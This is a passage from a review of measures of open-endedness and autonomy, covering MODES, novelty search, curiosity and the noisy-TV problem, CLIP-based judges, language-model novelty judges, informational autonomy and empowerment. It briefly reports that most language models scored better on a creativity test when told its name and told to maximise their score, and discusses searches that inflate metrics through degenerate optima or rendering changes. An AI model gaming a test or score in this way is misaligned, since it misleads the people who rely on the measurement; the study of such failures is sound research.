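Novelty continued to the end only at a high mutation rate. Dolson and colleagues attribute this to drift, which can keep new lineages alive for longer than t when mutation is heavy. So the score rose partly because of drift, which the baseline was supposed to remove. The high mutation rate also made the organisms less complex. This should worry anyone who wants to use these metrics as targets, because a search for high novelty could succeed just by raising the mutation rate.

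The second system was Avida, whose organisms, like Tierra's, are programs that copy themselves. Dolson and colleagues ran it 30 times in each condition. In an empty environment, where selection favours only efficient copying, complexity rose quickly, then fell and levelled off as the programs became leaner. In an environment that also rewards organisms for performing logical operations, complexity was still rising at the end of the runs. Novelty declined slowly, and its curve was almost identical to the curve for change, so the populations rarely returned to old solutions.

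These results agree with what was already known about both systems, which is reasonable evidence that the metrics detect what they should. But some of the agreement depends on an explanation given after the results were known. Both environments have only one niche, so a strict enough filter should have kept change at 1 or below in each, yet change was higher in the environment with logical tasks. Dolson and colleagues explain the difference as an unexpected benefit of having set t too low.

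To decide whether a trend is bounded, they recommend fitting several mathematical curves and checking whether the best one has a ceiling, since judging by eye whether a graph is flattening can mislead. Researchers had already done this for a laboratory experiment with the bacterium *E. coli* that has run for more than 60,000 generations, and a curve without a ceiling best described the growth in fitness. This is better than judging by eye, but it still extrapolates from the data collected so far.

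### New kinds of individual

MODES has no metric for *major transitions in individuality*, in which separate organisms become parts of a larger one that reproduces as a whole, as when single cells gave rise to animals. Dolson and colleagues consider such transitions a hallmark of open-endedness, place them at the top of their hierarchy, and invite others to propose a way to measure them. Some simulations, including Moreno and Ofria's DISHTINY, aim to produce these transitions.

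The gap is hard to fill because a program can only count the kinds of thing its author specified. Bedau and colleagues called this the "emergence problem" in 1998 and hoped it would be manageable. They argued that a big innovation at one level should disturb the statistics at others. For example, counters attached to cell types would have registered a burst of activity when multicellular life began. But such a burst is only a hint that something has happened at another level, and someone still has to find out what it was.

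Packard and colleagues describe two ways around the problem. Most researchers define an enormous space of possible entities and start the system in a small corner of it, which works until the system fills the space. A patent study of American-style technological invention instead used a learning algorithm to detect new clusters of technology as they formed, so nobody had to list them beforehand.

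### Whether the metrics fit other systems

López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, object to both activity statistics and MODES. They argue that the choice of components in activity statistics is arbitrary, and that the counters don't register when a component takes on a new function or becomes obsolete while it persists. They also think that MODES suits only particular systems, and that some of its metrics make sense only in Avida.

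Dolson and colleagues reported all four metrics on NK landscapes as well, so the claim about Avida is wrong if taken literally. A weaker version holds up, because the complexity metric needs a genome made of separate sites and a way to test the fitness effect of each one. Soros had to adapt an early version of the framework for Chromaria, a world of coloured circles that can reproduce only after finding a region that matches their colour. She identified species by their colour patterns and measured complexity by the number of elements in each agent's control network. The adapted metrics were useful for comparing versions of Chromaria, but there is no obvious way to compare 30 network elements with 30 informative sites in Avida.

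López-Díaz and colleagues propose a measure, Ω, that needs neither components nor a shadow run. It applies to any system with separate states, and rewards a system for settling into one repeating cycle after another:

Ω = (1/T²) Σ d × k,

where T is the length of the run, d is the time the system spends in a cycle and k is the number of states in that cycle. They tried it on random networks of 100 on-off switches, running each network for a million steps. Ordinary networks, which fall into one cycle and stay there, scored close to zero. Networks that occasionally switched between sets of rules could score much higher.

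Long cycles are a problem for this measure, as they were for statistical complexity. A system that spends a run of T steps in one cycle of k states scores about k/T, so over a million steps a cycle of 1,000 states scores about 0.001 and one of 500,000 states scores about 0.5. In tests on simple cellular automata, two rules scored highly because their arithmetic produces long exact repetitions. Rule 110, which Wolfram classed as complex, scored lower because it seldom returned to exactly the same state.

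Ω also requires the analyst to fix the list of possible states in advance, so it shares the emergence problem, as López-Díaz and colleagues acknowledge. Without a baseline, it cannot distinguish cycles that are useful to an organism from cycles that merely occur. López-Díaz and colleagues recommend reading Ω alongside information about fitness or survival, where available.

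## The view that novelty should be pursued instead of the goal

Activity statistics and MODES measure whether an evolving system keeps producing new things. Another approach is to select for novelty directly, without measuring progress towards a goal. Lehman and Stanley made the best-known case for this in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). They treat open-endedness as the continual production of novelty, and acknowledge that the more common view also requires new traits to be adaptive.

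### Why measures of progress mislead

An evolutionary search usually uses a *fitness function*, a score for how close each candidate is to the goal. High-scoring candidates reproduce with small random changes, and the cycle repeats. This works well when every step on the way to the goal raises the score. Lehman and Stanley call a problem *deceptive* if following the score rarely leads to the goal.

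Their example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when a person tries to pull two fingers out. To escape, the person must first push the fingers together, which seems to trap them more. A search that scored each attempt by the distance between the fingers would favor pulling harder, so it would not find the way out.

Evolving robots to walk poses a similar problem. In the first generations they all fall over, so a score for distance travelled favours the ones that fall furthest. A robot that swings its legs rhythmically but topples at once gets a low score, although walking depends on that rhythm. Visitors to Picbreeder, a website for breeding images, arrived at a recognisable skull by picking images that appealed to them. Rewarding resemblance to that skull was also a poor way to find it again, because its ancestors looked nothing like skulls.

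*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, also by Lehman and Stanley, argues that a score becomes less informative as the goal becomes more ambitious. Rewarding the intermediate steps requires knowing what they are, and nobody knows that for an ambitious goal. If this is right, it applies especially to open-endedness, where researchers hope for results they could not have described beforehand.

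Lehman and Stanley also cite biologists who doubt that selection is the main cause of growing complexity in nature. On this view, strong selection can limit complexity because it removes everything that departs from the current best. Lehman and Stanley concede that the idea is controversial.

### How novelty search works

*Novelty search* replaces the fitness function with a measure of how unusual a candidate's behaviour is.

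1. Choose a *behaviour descriptor*, the list of features by which the search decides whether two outcomes differ. For a robot in a maze, it could be the position where the robot stops.
2. Run every candidate and record its descriptor.
3. Compare it with the current population and with an *archive* of earlier behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. The candidate's novelty is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours: ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where μᵢ is the i-th nearest.
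4. If the novelty is above a threshold, add the behaviour to the archive.
5. Let the most novel candidates reproduce.

The program checks whether anyone has reached the goal only so that it knows when to stop.

Suppose that earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 3 metres along a corridor, and that k is 2.

- A robot that stops at 2.5 metres is 0.5 metres from each of its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 0.5.
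- A robot that stops at 8 metres is 5 and 6 metres from its nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 5.5.
- Once that robot is in the archive, another one that stops at 8 metres has distances of 0 and 5, so its novelty is only 2.5.

Lehman and Stanley give two reasons why a search for novelty need not wander endlessly. First, many different neural networks produce the same behaviour. A thousand networks that all drive the robot into the same corner count as one behaviour. Second, NEAT, the algorithm they used to evolve the networks, starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections, so the search tends to use up simple behaviours before it gets to complicated ones.

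### The maze experiment

They tested the idea with a simulated robot that had six sensors for the distance to the nearest wall and four for the direction of the goal. Both maps had dead ends close to the goal. To reach the goal on the hard map, the robot first had to go through areas much further from it than the dead ends. They ran NEAT 40 times on each map with each of three rewards, and changed nothing else.

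| Reward | Medium map: runs solved | Medium map: average attempts | Hard map: runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the final position | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| None (random selection) | 21 of 40 | not reported | 4 of 40 |

On the hard map, rewarding robots for closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting them at random. The algorithm and its settings were the same throughout, so the difference came from the reward.

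A second experiment used a two-legged robot in a physics simulation, with 50 runs for each reward. Robots evolved for novelty walked 4.04 metres on average in 15 seconds, and those evolved for distance walked 2.88 metres. The best walkers in the two groups covered 13.7 and 6.8 metres respectively.

Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is better in general. For example, it does not reward refining a solution once it has found one. They report that when Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009, selecting for novelty alone found solutions fastest, but selecting for both novelty and closeness to the goal found more exact ones.

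### The descriptor is also a proxy

The main objection to novelty search is that it still depends on a proxy. Lehman and Stanley themselves describe novelty as a proxy for the stepping stones that lead to a goal. Somebody has to choose the descriptor, and the search can only detect differences that the descriptor records. Lehman and Stanley chose final position as the descriptor because the task is to reach a certain place. The search therefore had information about what sort of thing the goal was, though not about where it was. A search for novel patterns of wheel movement would also have produced a lot of novelty, but it would probably have been much less successful at producing navigation.

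Their own tests on the hard map are the best evidence of how much this choice matters.

- *More detail.* They recorded 200 positions along each robot's route instead of only the last one. Novelty search did about as well as before, even with 400 numbers to compare.
- *Less detail.* They divided the maze into squares and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. Performance hardly changed until very few squares were left. The worst case, a four-by-four grid, took about three times as long as the original.
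- *The wrong detail.* They described each robot only by its distance from the goal. Robots in opposite corners of the maze can be equally far from the goal, so the search often mistook new behaviour for old. It solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs.

The last result counts against novelty search, but it counts more against the objective, because distance from the goal worked better as a descriptor than as a target. The distance contained some useful information, but rewarding robots for reducing it led them into the dead ends.

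Lehman and Stanley also removed two of the outer walls, so that robots could drive out into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Robots could keep reaching new final positions just by leaving in slightly different directions, and learning to avoid walls brought no extra reward. This is a degenerate optimum, in which novelty is high but the robots barely navigate. Selecting for closeness to the goal did no better, solving the maze in 2 of 100 runs, so the experiment doesn't support going back to the objective, but it does show that novelty search's success on the enclosed map depended on the walls.

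Even in an enclosed maze, novelty search can keep finding new positions long after a robot has reached the goal. Lehman and Stanley admit that this would not impress a human observer, and they leave the difference between what is new and what is interesting to future work.

*Quality-diversity search* is a compromise that brings back a score but uses it only to compare candidates of the same kind. Its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides the descriptor space into cells and keeps the best candidate in each. LeniaBreeder applies this to Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life, and describes patterns by features such as mass and speed. A heavy, slow pattern competes only with other heavy, slow patterns, so the search produces a collection of good examples instead of a single winner. But the designer now has to choose both a descriptor and a score.

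Some quality-diversity methods learn the descriptor from data. Kumar and colleagues doubt this is enough if the data comes from a single kind of simulation, because the images may be too similar for a network to learn the distinctions people care about.

### Noise that always looks new

Randomness is harder to keep out than an empty field, which builders can wall off. The problem is best known from reinforcement learning, where some agents are rewarded for curiosity, usually in proportion to how badly they predicted what they would see next. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the method and the discovery of its flaw to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991.

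*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) explains the flaw, known as the *noisy TV problem*, with a screen that changes to a random image whenever the agent takes a certain action. The agent can never learn to predict the next image, so its error stays high and it keeps watching. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this by putting a TV in a maze and giving the agents an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents found the reward consistently when the run was long enough. The study adds that a learner will also keep failing to predict something that isn't random if it is too weak to understand it or sees too little of it.

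*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests an agent in a grid of 900 cells. In half of the cells, each has its own fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In the other half, a coin toss sets every pixel anew on each visit. The best prediction for a random pixel is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 whether the pixel turns out black or white. Over 200 pixels, the combined error is √200 × 0.5 ≈ 7.07, and no amount of training can reduce it.

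Novelty search has the same weakness if its descriptor is the raw image. Two screens of random static differ in about 100 of their 200 pixels. Even after a million such screens, a new one will typically differ from the closest of them in more than 60 pixels, so static remains highly novel for as long as anyone runs the search.

Schmidhuber's own remedy was to reward the agent only for reducing its prediction error. Suppose an agent starts by guessing 0.5 for every pixel in both halves of the grid.

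| Cell | Error before learning | Error after learning | Reward for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 7.07 | 0 | 7.07 |
| Random pattern | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 |

The random cell now earns nothing, and the fixed one stops earning once the agent has learned it.

Another remedy is to ignore everything the agent can't influence, which excludes a TV that changes by itself. This fails if the agent has a remote control, because it can then change the picture. *BAMDP Shaping* also describes a TV that steps through an endless series of new images, which could trap an agent forever even under a method that isn't distracted by a TV flipping among a few preset images.

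*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended, for a given observer, if what it produces is both novel and learnable. The system's products are novel if later ones are increasingly hard to predict from what the observer knows at any given time, and learnable if seeing more of the earlier ones makes the later ones easier to predict. Static is not learnable, because the prediction error is 7.07 whether the observer has seen one screen or a million.

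This rules out pure noise, but two difficulties remain. First, whether a system qualifies depends on who is observing and how well they can learn. Encrypted text, for example, is noise to anyone without the key. Hughes and colleagues reply that the definition becomes objective once the observer is fixed, but they leave open whether all reasonable observers would agree about a given system. Second, as they also acknowledge, novelty and learnability don't guarantee coverage. A system that produced harder and harder chess puzzles forever could qualify without producing anything else.

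To apply the definition, researchers therefore need to choose an observer. Hughes and colleagues suggest asking people, or using language models to judge novelty and learnability.

### Image models as judges

Kumar and colleagues, including Stanley, had a similar idea for artificial life. Their method, ASAL, released in December 2024, uses a foundation model as the observer. They point out that novelty search needs a good space in which to compare behaviours, and hope that a model trained on a vast number of ordinary images can supply one.

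ASAL mainly uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the internet. CLIP turns an image or a piece of text into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, and training brings the embeddings of matching images and captions close together. Two embeddings that are nearly the same have a similarity close to 1. ASAL uses these similarities for three kinds of search.

- *Searching for a target.* The user describes an outcome in words, such as "a caterpillar", and the search looks for a simulation whose images are most similar to the description. The user can also give a sequence of descriptions for different moments.
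- *Searching for open-endedness.* The search compares each image from a run with all the earlier ones and records the highest similarity. The average of these values is the score, and lower is better.
- *Searching for variety.* The search looks for a set of simulations in which each one is as different as possible from its nearest neighbour.

The open-endedness score is very close to novelty search with one nearest neighbour, applied to the history of a single run. It averages each image's highest similarity to any earlier image, and lower is better. If the second image has a similarity of 0.9 to the first, and the third has similarities of 0.7 and 0.8 to the first two, the score is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. An image that repeats an earlier one gets a similarity of 1, so a loop does badly as soon as it starts to repeat, although it can do very well on statistical complexity or Ω. Static probably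 does badly too, because CLIP is likely to give most images of static nearly the same embedding.

The search for variety found Lenia patterns that resemble cells and bacteria under a microscope. In a simulation of flocking birds, it rediscovered flocking and found groups that snake or circle. When Kumar and colleagues replaced CLIP with DINOv2, a model trained only on images, the results looked slightly less varied, and comparing raw pixels was clearly worse. This supports using trained models, though the team judged the results by eye.

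They have demonstrated the search for open-endedness only on the family of rules that includes the Game of Life. They left out Lenia and the flocking simulation because early trials suggested that novelty is hard to sustain in them. They also left out neural cellular automata, which use a neural network as the rule, because these can produce almost anything and might not yield meaningful structure. That precaution is reasonable, but it leaves the score untested where a search would have the most freedom to exploit it.

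A judge of this kind also inherits several limits.

CLIP learned from images that people chose to put online and caption, so it is probably best at telling apart things that resemble familiar objects. A simulation could develop in ways that matter greatly to its organisms but that CLIP can barely distinguish.

The score is also based on only one rendering of the simulation, and a different colour scheme could change the score without changing the simulation. Neural cellular automata have no natural way to display a cell's state, so Kumar and colleagues let the search adjust the rendering as well. The search could therefore improve its score just by changing the rendering.

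CLIP also has no access to the mechanism behind the images. When Kumar and colleagues used the prompts "one cell" and then "two cells", they found rules that they describe as enabling self-replication. But the prompts only describe one picture and then another, and CLIP would score the images just as highly if the second cell had grown independently of the first. Multi-Scale Path Divergence avoids this particular problem because it is calculated from the movements of the parts.

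### A second model that sets the targets

*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (Baid, Erlebach and colleagues, September 2025) introduced ASAL++, which adds a second model to ASAL. Gemma-3, a small open model from Google, takes a video of the latest simulation as input and generates the next target in words. ASAL then adjusts the simulation to match that target, and the cycle repeats. The simulation has to match only the newest target in one version, and all the targets so far in the other.

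They ran each version on Lenia from nine starting prompts, with eight rounds of 2,000 optimisation steps each. They scored open-endedness within a simulation as one minus the greatest similarity between a frame and any earlier frame, so a higher score means more open-endedness. With only the newest target, the score averaged 0.052, so a typical frame had a similarity of about 0.95 to the closest earlier one. The score rose by 0.009 ± 0.004 between the first round and the last. With the whole list of targets, it rose by 0.002 ± 0.004, which is no clear change.

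The first figure is weak evidence for Baid and colleagues' conclusion that ASAL++ increases diversity. The score rose for seven of the nine starting prompts and fell for two, and a standard t-test on the nine changes falls just short of significance at the 5% level. Each round also started from the best settings of the previous round, so the final simulations had been through eight times as many optimisation steps as the first. Without a comparison run of the same length on a fixed target, it is hard to know whether the new targets caused the increase.

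The targets reflected Gemma-3's tendencies. Starting from "a pepperoni pizza", it generated "pulsating bioluminescence". Baid and colleagues suspect that its training data links images like these with biology. The model was meant to keep the search moving, but it could get stuck. In the version that kept the whole list, a run that began with a flower had "fragment" in each of its last four targets.

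### How reliable language models are as judges of novelty

Researchers also use language models to judge whether a text or an idea is new, and here other people's judgements are available for comparison.

Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, found the noisy-TV problem in a popular creativity test. The test asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, and the score is the average distance between the embeddings of the first seven valid words. In people, the score agrees with other tests of creativity. But none of the language model families that Nakajima and colleagues tested scored higher than lists of nouns picked at random from a dictionary database. Most families also did better when the prompt named the test and told them to maximise their score.

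To solve this, the new test requires appropriateness as well as novelty. The model gets a cue word and must give ten nouns that differ from one another but relate to the cue. For "unity", one model's answers included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". A model gets a novelty score only if its words are, on average, significantly closer to the cue than random words are, which excludes random output much as requiring learnability excludes static.

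The requirement is low, however. Every model passed it at every setting, so the final ranking still orders the models by novelty, among lists that are at least somewhat relevant. A model that gave one or two related words and filled the rest of the list at random would probably pass and score very well. Smaller models generally ranked higher than larger ones, whose words were more relevant but less varied. Whether that makes the smaller models more creative depends on how much relevance one thinks creativity requires.

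In that test, a formula measured novelty. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (October 2026), Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues examined language models that judge novelty themselves. They collected papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and kept only those whose reviewers clearly agreed about originality. The novel papers also had ratings in the top tenth of their area, and the unoriginal ones had ratings in the bottom tenth. For a second comparison, they replaced the unoriginal papers with ideas that a language model had written in a single attempt. Six models then judged which of two ideas was more novel, or whether a single idea was novel.

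The judges were very sensitive to the wording of the question. One prompt told the judge that reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not. Another asked which idea was novel without mentioning reviewers. When one idea in each pair came from a language model, leaving out the reviewers lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by 52.6 percentage points and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. On pairs of human papers, the same change lowered its accuracy by only about 7 points, and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 21. GPT-5.4 was therefore steadier than Claude on human work but less steady on machine-written ideas, which are what people usually want such judges to assess.

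Sternlicht and colleagues can't be certain that every machine-written idea was less novel than the paper it was paired with. An expert checked 30 pairs, mostly ones the strongest judge had got wrong, and sided with the human idea every time. But the evidence of instability doesn't depend on these labels, because if a judge gives two different verdicts on the same pair, at least one must be wrong.

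The obvious remedies helped little. Giving the judges summaries of related papers improved some and made no difference to others. In a few cases, it led a judge to dismiss an idea that combined two known concepts in a new way, because the summaries included a paper on each concept. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 at ten times the cost, even with unlimited web search. Two systems designed to assess novelty did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt.

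With the standard prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 did well, scoring 88.9 out of 100 when it judged single ideas from the mixture of novel papers and machine-written ideas. But these were extreme cases, chosen to be easy to tell apart, and a search that selects for novelty has to compare candidates that are much more alike. Sternlicht and colleagues tested a closer case by having the judges compare ideas from a stronger and a weaker model of the same family. Changing only the prompt reversed between a quarter and a third of the verdicts on average, and moved the stronger model's share of wins by as much as 29 points. A team that tries several prompts and keeps the one that seems best could therefore report a large gain in novelty without changing its system.

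## The view that autonomy is control over one's own future

Autonomy depends on where a system's behaviour comes from, which a search that rewards novelty can ignore. Many developers of AI agents measure autonomy by how long a system works without help, while some researchers in artificial life and information theory have stayed closer to the original sense of self-government. They consider a system autonomous to the extent that its own past, rather than its surroundings, determines what it does next.

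Researchers who hold this view use two main proxies for autonomy. One is how well a system's present state predicts its next one. The other, *empowerment*, is how much difference an agent's actions could make to where it ends up. Both are amounts of mutual information, but they can give opposite results for the same system. In *Autonomy*, the introduction to a special issue of *BioSystems*, Boden (2008) called the word a buzzword of artificial life and warned readers not to expect the issue's clarifications of it to be consistent with one another.

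### Systems that predict themselves

Nils Bertschinger and his colleagues, whose *Autonomy* (2008) appeared in that issue, were surprised that hardly anyone had proposed a quantitative measure. They divide the world into a system, S, and an environment, E, and offer two formulas:

- A* = I(S next; S now)
- A = I(S next; S now | E) = H(S next | E) − H(S next | S now, E)

The vertical bar means "given", so H(S next | E) is the uncertainty about the system's next state that remains for someone who knows the environment's history. A* is how much knowing the system's present state reduces uncertainty about its next one. A is the same reduction for someone who also knows the environment's history.

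If a clock cycles through n phases, one per step, and an observer is equally likely to find it in any of them, the entropy of its next phase is log₂ n bits. Its present phase determines the next one, so A* is also log₂ n bits. A* is 3.58 bits for a dial with 12 positions and 16.4 bits for a clock that counts the seconds of a day.

The environment doesn't affect the clock, so knowing the environment doesn't help predict the clock, and A is also log₂ n. The clock is a degenerate optimum for both formulas, and it is the same long, repetitive loop that scored highly on statistical complexity. It does determine its own future in a literal sense, but people building an autonomous robot want it to respond to its surroundings.

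Anil Seth's version uses forecasts instead of entropies. *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010) defines *G-autonomy* as the extent to which a variable's own past helps to predict it, compared with predictions from the past of its environment. As in his measure of emergence, the score comes from the variance of the forecasting errors:

G-autonomy = ln (variance using the environment's past / variance using the environment's past and its own)

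Seth tried the measure on simple models from artificial life, including a flock and an evolved predator and prey, and the results agreed well with intuition.

G-autonomy is closely related to A. Barnett, Barrett and Seth proved in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that comparing forecasts in this way is equivalent to measuring the information that flows from one variable to another when the variables follow bell curves. By the same arithmetic, a G-autonomy of ln 2, where a variable's own past halves the variance of the forecasting error, corresponds to half a bit of A. G-autonomy also has the same problem with clocks, in a worse form. The position of an ideal pendulum follows exactly from its previous two positions, so adding its own past reduces the forecasting error to zero and makes its G-autonomy infinite.

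### What conditioning on the environment changes

Conditioning on the environment does not change the result for a clock, but it can reverse it for other systems. Here are three, each with two states.

- *Follower.* A lamp switches on and off by itself at alternate steps. The system is a bulb that copies the lamp one step later.
- *Leader.* The bulb alternates by itself, and the lamp copies it one step later.
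- *Switch.* At every step someone tosses a coin, and the switch changes position if the coin lands heads. The coin is the environment.

| System | A* (bits) | A (bits) | A* − A (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock with 12 phases | 3.58 | 3.58 | 0 |
| Follower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leader | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Switch | 0 | 1 | −1 |

For the follower, A is right and A* is wrong. The bulb's present state predicts its next one only because the lamp is regular, and it adds nothing to a prediction made from the lamp. For the leader, A* is right and A is wrong. The bulb determines what happens and the lamp follows it, but A is zero because the lamp's behavior already reveals what the bulb will do.

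These two systems produce identical recordings, in which the bulb and the lamp alternate and are always in opposite states, so no formula that uses only the recordings can tell the leader from the follower. Bertschinger and his colleagues recommend A when the system can't influence its environment and A* when it has full control. This is sensible, but it requires knowing which controls the other, which is much of what one wanted to find out. They say the ambiguity remains when the influence runs both ways.

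Their remedy is a causal version of the measure for cases where the investigator knows how the parts interact. In the example, the investigator would set the bulb by hand and watch what happens next. Setting the leader changes the leader's next state, while setting the follower doesn't change the follower's. Albantakis (2021) points out in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* that the causal version of A* is almost the same quantity as Hoel's effective information. The difference is that Bertschinger and his colleagues set each state as often as it normally occurs, whereas effective information sets all states equally often.

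Intervening doesn't show whether the switch or the coin controls the switch's next position. Neither the switch's current position nor the coin predicts the next position alone, but together they determine it, and changing either one by hand changes the outcome. *Autonomy* concedes that in such cases one can't attribute causation to the system or the environment alone. Partial information decomposition would at least classify this bit separately, as synergistic information. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, used that framework to track the autonomy of learning agents during training, in a grid where they collect food and in a task where they learn to imitate a repeating pattern.

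Memory raises a different problem. Albantakis analysed small simulated agents that had evolved to solve a maze-like task. Some versions of the task required an agent to remember what a signal meant. Given the last four sensor states, A was about 1 bit for the agents from those versions and about 0 for the agents that needed no memory. But Albantakis suspects that the extra bit was information the agents had picked up from the environment earlier, in which case a longer sensor history would remove it. With a long enough history, A may measure only the random noise inside the system's own parts.

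This seems like a serious problem for applying the measure to a learner, because almost everything a learner knows came from outside at some time. *Autonomy*, a later research report (Bertschinger 2009), found that measured autonomy is closely related to memory. Whether that memory counts in the system's favour depends on how much history one conditions on. With a short history, whatever the agent has remembered counts towards its autonomy, but with a very long one, only chance events inside the agent and any clock it contains count.

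### Where an individual ends

All these formulas require a line between the system and its environment to be drawn first. In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) tried to use the formulas to draw this line. Biologists disagree about what counts as an individual. For example, most worker ants don't reproduce, but the colony persists and adapts. A virus can't complete its life cycle without the machinery of a cell. Krakauer and colleagues imagine visitors to another planet who need a procedure for finding individuals without knowing what kind of life to expect.

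They add a third quantity, nC, for "non-closure":

nC = I(S next; E | S now)

This is the information that reaches the system from its environment and that the system's own state did not already predict. The total information about the next state is the same however one divides the credit for it, so

A* + nC = A + I(S next; E), and therefore A* − A = I(S next; E) − nC.

The difference A* − A is called *non-trivial informational closure*. It is large when a system carries a lot of information about its environment but receives little new information from it. The difference is zero for the clock, which carries no information about anything else, so this measure excludes the degenerate case that A and A* failed to exclude.

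The difference measure has a problem of its own, though. If the follower copies a clock with n phases instead of a lamp, its difference is log₂ n bits, the maximum for a system with n states. A slave clock wired to a master clock therefore gets the highest possible score for its number of states.

Krakauer and colleagues expect single organisms to score high on A, and communities or colonies to score high on A* − A, which they associate with complex synergy between an individual and its environment. This is hard to reconcile with their algebra, because synergy makes A* smaller than A, as they note elsewhere in the chapter. The switch, a case of pure synergy, scores −1 on A* − A. Perhaps they use "synergy" more loosely when discussing colonies, but then the formula needs another justification.

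To find a boundary, they start with a few variables and add others one at a time. A variable belongs to the individual if adding it raises autonomy and lowers nC. The second condition matters because, as they prove, neither A nor A* ever falls when the system grows. For example, adding an unrelated wall clock to a mouse would raise both by log₂ n bits. But it would leave nC unchanged, since the clock explains nothing about what the mouse takes in from outside, so the second condition excludes it.

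The chapter is a set of derivations, and it acknowledges that it doesn't explain how to choose the variables. It also says the choice of time scale is critical, because there may be no regularities to find over very short or very long intervals. Finally, it requires individuals to have some way of correcting their own errors, which it presents as the difference between living things and other physical systems. None of its formulas includes that requirement, although theories of agency based on self-maintenance start from it.

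### Empowerment

A clock can predict itself perfectly and do nothing. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure that depends on what an agent can do. The *empowerment* of a situation is the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of actions and the state that results from it:

E(s) = max I(actions; state after T steps), starting from s

The maximum is taken over all ways of choosing among the actions, including choosing some more often than others. The analyst sets T, the number of steps. When chance plays no part, empowerment is log₂ of the number of distinct states the agent can be in after T steps.

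In one step on a grid, an agent can move in any of four directions or stay put. If it tries to move into a wall, it stays where it is.

| Position | Distinct outcomes | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 |
| Corridor | 3 | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 |
| Dead end | 2 | log₂ 2 = 1 |
| Walled in | 1 | log₂ 1 = 0 |

In the corridor, two of the five actions are moves into walls, so they have the same result as staying put. An agent that picked among all five at random would stay put three times in five, and the mutual information would be 1.37 bits. Making the three outcomes equally likely raises it to 1.58 bits. The definition of empowerment uses the maximum because the mutual information depends on how the agent chooses its actions. With two steps on the open floor, the agent can reach 13 different cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits.

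When outcomes depend partly on chance, empowerment measures how much the agent's actions influence them, not just how many are possible. Suppose the floor is so slippery that every action sends the agent to one of the same five cells at random. Five outcomes are still possible, but the agent's actions don't affect which one occurs, so its empowerment is zero. A television that shows random pictures whatever the agent does also adds nothing to empowerment, although it trapped agents that sought novelty.

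The clock has no actions to choose from, so it also scores zero. But empowerment has gaps that self-prediction doesn't. On an open floor, a remote-controlled toy car scores the same 2.32 bits as a car that steers itself, because the formula includes only the effect of the actions and not their source. An agent could also stay still forever without lowering its score, because the probabilities in the formula serve only to compute the maximum.

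Most work on empowerment has used it as a reward that an agent can pursue when it has no task. Such an agent tends to seek positions from which many outcomes are possible. In a walled grid, the middle is better than a corner. For a pendulum with a motor, the best state is balanced upright, because a small push can then send it either way.

### Empowerment as a target for assistance

An assistant could also try to raise somebody else's empowerment. Most designs for assistive robots work out what a person is trying to do and then help with that, which goes badly if the guess is wrong. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, short for "Assistance via Empowerment", proposed to give the person more control over the environment and leave the goal to them. The assistant's reward is

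R = R original + c × (empowerment of the person)

where the first term covers general requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets how much the second one matters.

Their first test was a small grid in which heavy blocks trapped a simulated person, and an assistant could move the blocks but not see the person's goal. They ran 100 trials for each setting, and a trial failed if the person hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps. These are the results when the person started in the middle with a block on each side:

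| Assistant | Goal reached | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers the goal from every cell of the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

The assistants that inferred goals sometimes put a block on top of the person's real goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further clues, and the trial ran out of time. The empowering assistant avoided this because it didn't rely on a guess about the goal. However, it was slower, and Du and colleagues accept that inference is better when the possible goals are few and known.

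Empowerment is too slow to compute while a person is playing a game, so Du and colleagues replaced it with a faster measure. From each state, the program tries a few sequences of random actions and takes the variance of the final positions, treating a high variance as a high degree of control. This variance is a proxy for empowerment, which is itself a proxy, and it brings back a problem that empowerment had solved. On the slippery floor, random actions produce a high variance even though the agent controls nothing. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes about the same amount of noise everywhere and is sensitive to departures from that. On the grid, it worked nearly as well as empowerment, with success rates of 99% and 100% in the two main settings, but the person needed more steps.

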